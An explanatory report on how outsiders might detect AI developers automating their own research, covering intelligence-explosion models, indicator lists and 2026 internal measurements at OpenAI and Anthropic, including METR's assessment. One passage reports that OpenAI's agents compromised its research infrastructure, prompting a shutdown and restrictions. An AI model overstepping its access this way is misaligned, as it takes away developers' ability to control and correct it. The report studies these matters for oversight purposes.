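# Outward signs that an AI developer is automating its own research

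## What an outside observer is trying to detect

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The leading developers already automate part of this work, and some of them intend to automate all of it. If one succeeded, its AI systems could build better AI systems, which could build better ones still, and progress might speed up a great deal before anyone outside the company knew. An outward sign is a change that research automation might cause and that people without access to the company could observe, such as customers losing capacity or a stop in hiring. The value of a sign depends on what the observer is looking for and how fast that could happen.

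### The work, and what automating it means

Nobody outside the AI companies has a full picture of their research work, but a rough one comes from a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets and simulated environments. AI has got furthest with the engineers' work. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand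 new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and scores each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At 2, a human still drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Epoch AI built the list because the usual proxies for automation, such as training compute or the length of task a model can finish, miss parts of the job, which ranges from fine-tuning a small language model to coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

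Automation comes in degrees, so an observer needs a threshold. Using AI for research can't be the threshold, because leading developers have done that for some time, and several companies published their own measurements of it in 2026. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes a three-stage path based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles sub-tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. The change worth detecting is the move from the second stage to the third.

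### How a software-only loop would run

A software-only loop is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI does the next round of research, while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Software here means everything except the chips: the neural network's design, the training methods, the data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the loop in the most detail.

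The loop starts when a developer finishes training a model that can do research. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run many copies. For a frontier model of early 2025, Forethought estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The developer assigns a large share of these copies to work on AI software. If they find a change that halves the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies to search for the next improvement. Other discoveries make each copy more capable instead of reducing the computing it needs. Forethought considers these more important, though they are much harder to measure.

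The first automated researchers may need thousands of seconds of running time to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

Whether the loop then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought's toy model begins with one AI system that writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and the loop slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the number of doublings reaches infinity after 8 months, though physical limits would stop the loop sooner. The dividing line is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the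 workforce.

Forethought condenses all this into one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings slow down if *r* is below 1 and speed up if it is above 1. The literature calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

### Why the chip count can stay the same

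Most proposals for monitoring AI focus on hardware, such as who owns how many chips and how much computing went into a training run. New data centres are similar evidence, since they house the chips.

A developer can start a software-only loop without buying or building anything. It divides its chips between serving compute, which runs models for customers, and research compute, which covers experiments, training, data generation and the company's own research agents. To run the loop, it can reassign chips from serving customers, or give agents the chips that become free when a training run ends. Forethought argues that because each chip does more useful work after every software gain, measures based on computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers.

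A developer would have a motive to move chips from serving customers to internal research. Ten of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised the trade-off between serving customers and speeding up internal research. One thought that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

In practice, the amount of hardware would not stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If anything, this makes automation harder to detect. Chip counts rise steeply with or without it, so a rising count is only weak evidence that a company has automated its research.

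### From a change inside to a number outside

An outside observer can detect an internal change only if it leaves a trace outside the company, somebody measures that trace, and the observer interprets the measurement correctly. For example, a developer that moves a tenth of its chips from customers to research agents might tighten its usage limits, and somebody might log those limits over several months. The observer would then have to judge why they tightened.

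Automating research sometimes leaves no outward trace. If a software gain cuts the computing that each customer request needs, the developer can move chips to research in the same month without customers noticing. Toner and colleagues warn that a company could also sideline its human researchers before its hiring and firing change. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), a team led from the AI governance research group GovAI, expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, while people still do the tasks that AI cannot, so headcount could even rise. Products and revenue may be just as uninformative. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy lags behind.

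In other cases, automation leaves a trace, but the available data are too coarse to measure it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, had to take research headcounts for four AI companies from a commercial database that groups researchers and engineers with operations and product staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers, which is one of the most informative quantities.

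An observer may measure a change at a developer accurately and still attribute it to the wrong cause. For example, investors' demands can lead a developer to shift computing power between customers and research, and a funding cycle can stop hiring.

### Four measures of a sign's worth

A sign's detection rate is the probability that it appears if research automation is under way, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it appears if automation is not under way. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which seeing the sign should multiply an observer's odds that automation is under way. The lag is the time between the change inside the company and when an outsider can recognise it.

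In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has automated its research, which is odds of 1 to 9. She watches for one sign over six months, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so seeing the sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sign appears, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which means the alarm is still false three times out of four. If it doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and her probability drops to about 5%.

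A sign with a high detection rate is still weak evidence if it is almost as common without automation. For example, a sign that appears in 90% of cases with automation and 80% of cases without it has a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Seeing it would raise an observer's estimate of the probability of automation from 10% to about 11%. A rising chip count is probably this kind of sign.

For real signs, the two rates are judgements, because there is no collection of known past cases to count. They also depend on the time allowed. Because of the lag, a sign that nearly always appears eventually can have a poor detection rate within six months.

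### How late is too late

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months, with humans doing most of the research. Two other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, imply doubling about every 6.6 and 3.6 months. Forethought roughly estimates that under full automation, the first doublings would each take a month or two. The pace after that depends on *r*. The table gives Forethought's doubling times for two values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes one month, and adds where each case stands after two quarters.

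| Case | Successive doubling times | Two quarters after the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-led pace of 2025 | about 180 days each | one doubling |
| Automated research, *r* = 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 days | between three and four doublings |
| Automated research, *r* = 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 days | at whatever limit physics sets, unless *r* has fallen |

A sign that lags by two quarters arrives one doubling late at the human-led pace, which leaves time for an audit or a new rule. At *r* = 0.7, software has improved roughly thirteenfold by the time the sign arrives. That is uncomfortable, but progress is slowing and the warning is still useful. At *r* = 3, the intervals between doublings add up to only about 80 days, however many doublings are counted, so the sign arrives about three months after that period ends.

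Forethought estimated from past progress in AI software that *r* is roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing during that period and would not grow in a software-only loop. The fast case, *r* = 3, is above this adjusted range, but even at *r* = 2 the same calculation gives about 100 days, still well short of two quarters.

The opposing view is that computing would run short, because ideas have to be tested on chips, and a million automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before. Whitfill and Wu reduce the dispute to a single parameter, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing caps the research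 effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then need returns to research so high that a constant number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between the two as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute in raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which means easy substitution. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means no substitution. The same 27 observations therefore support either conclusion, depending on how research compute is measured. Both estimates also assume that research compute stayed at a third of training compute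 in every company and every year. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, because a constant factor drops out of the regression, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would distort them, and the second estimate is more sensitive to this.

Forethought proposed several ways around the shortage. Software gains also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs and poor designs before an experiment uses any chips. Retraining is a separate source of delay, because a frontier training run takes months, but a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and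 leave a factor of ten for a more powerful model. These are reasons to think that workarounds exist, but they don't establish how much speed the workarounds would recover, and Forethought accepts that the need for them could lower *r* substantially.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the output it gets per unit of computing, and shows that both must improve fast enough for an explosion. With computing and human staff fixed, 49% of the simulations produced one. In most simulations the tighter constraint was the return on efficiency, which has a central estimate of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) against a threshold of 1. But the model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and for training, so the 49% does not answer Whitfill and Wu, and the matter remains unsettled.

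Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold differently, using a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). They calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9%, and they see evidence that it has been rising. By that estimate, the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though they do not rule it out for the near future. An observer therefore has to plan for both slow and fast progress. A sign that lags by two quarters is useful if shortages of computing hold the loop back, but nearly useless otherwise.

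### Two published lists of indicators

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues at CSET published a list of fourteen things to watch. Chan and colleagues at GovAI published their own list of fourteen in March. The CSET list is grouped into broad abilities of AI models, benchmarks of research skills, and signs from inside companies. The GovAI list is sorted by how one would collect the data: experiments on models, staff surveys, operational records and organisational figures. The lists overlap a good deal, and many of the items depend on information that outsiders can't get.

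| Indicator | List | What an outsider can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores and length of tasks completed | Both | Good data on released models, none on an internal model unless the company grants access |
| Number and type of research staff | Both | Estimates from LinkedIn and similar sources |
| Division of computing or research spending among uses | Both | Rough estimates from reported spending, without detail on use |
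| Computing needed for a given level of performance | Both | Estimates from released models, with training compute often undisclosed since 2024 |
| Researchers' views of how much AI helps them | Both | Anecdotes; regular surveys need the company's cooperation |
| Gap between internal and released models | Toner and colleagues | Whatever the company discloses |
| Size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI | Toner and colleagues | Company data only |
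| Researchers' use of time, AI's part in major decisions, actions AI may take without approval | Chan and colleagues | Company data only |

Chan and colleagues suggest researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as feasible starting points for third parties estimating metrics from public sources. Both lag behind the automation they are meant to detect. Toner and colleagues class signs from inside companies as trailing indicators, and Chan and colleagues say that many of their own metrics record automation after it has occurred, when there may be less time to intervene. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, because a model can do a task before a company relies on it for that task, but they don't measure whether the company uses the model.

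Observers would still face difficulties even if they had company data. Toner and colleagues describe disclosure so far as patchy and voluntary, and say companies have an incentive to release whatever supports a story for investors. Chan and colleagues point out that companies may also be tempted to understate automation for fear of government intervention.

Participants in the CSET workshop who had strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other a plateau, and each could explain the other's evidence without changing its view. When a model fails at something simple, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, the first camp can blame poor software tools that will soon be fixed. When AI takes over more research tasks, the second can answer that those were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall on the rest. Toner and colleagues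 conclude that new data may not resolve the disagreement, and that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The hardest tasks, such as setting research direction, may produce little data until shortly before full automation. Chan and colleagues describe a related problem. If one human task remains a bottleneck, the metrics could show extensive automation but no acceleration, and automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

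This finding is about forecasting an explosion. Outward signs bear mainly on a narrower question, whether a company has already handed its research to AI. An observer could answer that question correctly and still not know whether *r* is above 1.

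## What companies and assessors have measured from the inside

Testing an outward sign requires knowing something about what the company was doing when the sign appeared. Much more became known about OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when both companies published internal measurements and METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to these accounts, by autumn AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of the research work at both companies, while people still chose the direction.

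### Agent labour at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI added up the running time of the coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves) in its research organisation and converted it into eight-hour "agent-workdays" to compare it with human labour. Before June 2026 the total was smaller than the time people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The count includes agents running side by side and the subagents that other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 therefore means about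 25 hours of combined running time per human workday, not three days of finished research. An agent that spends four hours on a dead end still adds half an agent-workday.

Spending also rose. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running models) a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, both at the prices outside developers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

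In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing capacity also grew significantly over the same period. More chips allow more experiments with or without agents, so this count can't separate the two causes.

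Some of the most convincing evidence comes from how often researchers ask colleagues for help, rather than from their own estimates of how useful AI is to them. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

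People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, every category had grown since January, but high-level planning still made up only a minimal fraction of the output. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI was therefore still at the stage where AI handles sub-tasks under human direction.

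### Code and AI-led research at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published the figures days after filing to go public, when it had a reason to look productive.

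Other tests came closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In a more open-ended project, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

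Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the researcher's next step with the one a model proposed. Mythos Preview's proposal was better 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. The trend is more informative than the 64%, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone astray.

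In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing. The research measure separates work in which AI collaborates from work that AI leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the research direction. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). An observer who used the share of code written by AI to estimate automation would have arrived at a figure about three times as high.

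### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's progress from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

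The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores how capable models are. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

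When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR leaves open two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

The baseline also affects the result. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so METR is comparing the past year with a period when the industry was already moving fast. But Anthropic's own progress may have been unusually slow then, which METR lists as one reason the true acceleration could be lower.

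METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for the pooled estimate of 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

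Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Readers can dispute the index calculation, but they largely have to trust METR on the 80%.

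### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic gave a lower public figure in its August risk report, three months before METR's assessment. The report described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating, or no longer registering further gains. In April, Anthropic had still described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI.

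A private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

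Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this number. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its review, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

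The August statement and METR's estimate conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was describing the speed-up due to AI, whereas METR's factor of two includes every cause. With 80% credited to AI, METR's figures give about 1.7, which is below two. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and the public could not tell which from the wording.

### How far code and surveys can be trusted

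Staff estimates are the weakest of the internal measures. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also had reason to doubt such estimates from its early 2025 trial with software developers, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI although the developers believed it had made them faster. In an update, METR (2026) judged that AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did then, but its newer data are very weak evidence of how much, partly because the participants are no longer representative.

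A fourfold gain can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes a company whose employees do everything four times faster from one with four times as many employees, which is worth much less. A third possibility is that the tasks employees did in a given week would have taken four times as long without AI. That can be true without much effect on progress, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview was worth as much as making employees about 1.55 times faster at everything.

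Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but interpreting the counts requires a model. METR researcher Kwa (2026) asked what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output, and gave a personal view that some colleagues dispute. In the simplest model, researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, so output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

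The result barely depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift their time away from coding, and AI must make coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. That frees enough time for other work to raise total output 2.75-fold. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, a 4.2-fold speed-up is enough to produce the same eightfold increase, and total output rises 3.07-fold.

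However, code written with AI may be wordier. In METR's early trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 cuts the increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, researchers' output rises only 1.84- to 2.08-fold. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5-fold.

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing for experiments and training runs. Redwood Research estimates the pace of algorithmic research as labour speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment computing raised to the power 0.45. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If researchers really were four times faster and experiment computing stayed the same, algorithmic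 research would go 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead of four, algorithmic research would go about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If better software has doubled the pace of overall progress, algorithmic progress must be going two to three times as fast. Assuming that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times more productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, but their reports have the same weaknesses as the March survey.

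So the code data imply that researchers were about 2.5 times as productive in the spring, while METR's estimate implies a much larger gain by October. Real growth probably explains part of the difference. Kwa reports that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's figure also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. The true acceleration may also be nearer 1.4 than 1.9, or something besides labour may have contributed to it.

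### More computing as a rival explanation

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation, because a company that gives its researchers more chips for experiments should make faster progress even if AI adds nothing to their work. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so Anthropic didn't speed up just by training bigger models. But a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its main training runs, so METR's conclusion doesn't rule out extra chips for experiments as a cause.

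Growth in experiment computing could explain the change only if it had sped up, because steady growth also supported the earlier pace. By a rough estimate from Redwood Research's formula, twice the experiment computing the old pace required would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast without help from AI. Doubling overall progress without that help would take nearly eight times the computing. On these estimates, extra computing could account for the fifth of the acceleration that METR does not credit to AI, but hardly for all of it.

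The exponents are uncertain, though, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for computing somewhat plausible. Twice the experiment computing would then give a pace of 1.4, as high as METR's pooled estimate, and doubling the pace would take less than four times the computing. Some of the extra research compute also runs AI agents, which is itself automation, so only the computing used for experiments is an alternative explanation to AI labour.

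Quarterly figures for how much computing Anthropic uses for experiments would settle the matter. METR had planned to check a related figure, the split of computing between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What could have reached an outsider

Outsiders could not have observed most of these changes. The share of code that Claude writes, the 26% of research that it leads and the quiet help channels at OpenAI are known only because the companies published them.

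The faster rise in capabilities was big enough to notice, since anyone can test released models. But in a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities an intrinsically lagging measure, visible only once a model has the new abilities. METR adds that crediting AI for the acceleration requires first estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed. Outsiders also saw a weaker version of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the trend in released models alone could look like a single jump followed by the usual pace.

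Agents also used a lot of computing. OpenAI's figures imply that for every 1,000 people in its research organisation, the top 100 used at least $700,000 of inference a day at list prices and the next 400 at least $240,000, for a total of at least $940,000. The inference costs OpenAI less than that. An outsider would have seen this use only as part of the company's total computing, mixed with training, experiments and customers' requests.

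OpenAI's safety restrictions that summer provide a rarer kind of evidence, sudden internal changes with known dates. On July 20, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, fell sharply. Anyone with records of OpenAI's service limits or power use from that month can check whether they show the drop.

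A second restriction, on August 7, was probably invisible from outside. It limited work on Astra, OpenAI's most capable class of models, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

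## Computing capacity moved from customers to experiments

A developer that wants more chips for its research agents can reassign chips that serve customers, who tend to notice when a service gets worse. This is the most direct way for research automation on existing hardware to affect people outside the company, but simple arithmetic limits how much capacity an observer should expect the developer to move.

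### What a company gains by cutting service

At any moment, a company's computing capacity divides into three uses:

total compute = serving compute + research compute + idle compute

If a company's total computing capacity is fixed, research can grow only by using capacity that now serves customers or sits idle. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, of which 30 serve customers, 65 do research and 5 sit idle. If it halves the capacity that serves customers, research can grow from 65 units to 80, a gain of 23%. If it stops serving customers altogether, research can grow to 95, a gain of 46%. A company that already uses most of its capacity for research therefore has little customer capacity left to move.

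While people do the thinking, the pace of research rises by less than its compute does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Redwood Research's formula to combine labour and research compute. By that formula, 23% more research compute makes software progress about 10% faster, and 46% more makes it about 19% faster. Full automation would increase the effect because the labour would also run on chips. If labour and research compute both grew by 23%, the pace would also rise by 23%.

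Tadepalli argues that when AI makes a company's researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. But in the worked case, doubling research compute takes 65 more parts, and customers use only 30, so the company would need new chips. Leading developers get those quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, a company adds 15% to its capacity in about five weeks, as much as it would free by halving service in the worked case.

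A company is more likely to give its new chips to research than to reassign chips that already serve customers. Serving capacity then stays the same while demand rises, and usage limits tighten because more people share the same chips.

A company can also hand its experiments to AI without changing the customers' share of computing capacity. If agents take over experiments that people used to run, the same chips do the same kind of work, and no term in the identity above changes. There is plenty of room for this. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs that produce released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

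AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the worked case, that would be about 8 of the 65 research parts. If the share rose to half, AI-driven work would take up about 25 more parts, nearly as many as all the customers use, but customers wouldn't notice the change.

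### How the companies divide their computing

The best-documented estimate of how a leading developer splits its computing budget between customers and research is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference for customers, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion, which brings research and training to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. The share would be 69% with no adjustment and 77% with three years, so the assumption about amortisation makes little difference. A bigger weakness is that the figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

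For 2025, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's split at roughly even. For Anthropic that year, it combined a reported $4.1 billion for training models with an inference cost of $2.7 billion, which it calculated from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. It calls the Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

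Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which draws on the share prospectus Anthropic published that October.

The table repeats the worked case's calculation for each company. It leaves out idle time, because the spending figures don't list it separately, and it assumes that everything Anthropic did not spend on serving in 2026 went to research.

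| Company and period | Research share of compute spending | Gain to research from halving service | Gain from ending service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 18% | 36% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | about 100% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 33% | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than two thirds | under 25% | under 50% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 13% | 27% |
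| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

By 2025, research had fallen from about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending to about half, even though AI was taking on more of the company's research work. Research spending rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion, but customers' use grew faster. An observer who expected automation to raise the research share would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was turning away from research. At Anthropic, the research share rose as serving customers fell from about 40% of spending in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, though the size of that drop is uncertain because the two figures rest on different accounting. Since the research share moved in opposite directions at two companies that were both automating, its direction is not much use as a sign of automation.

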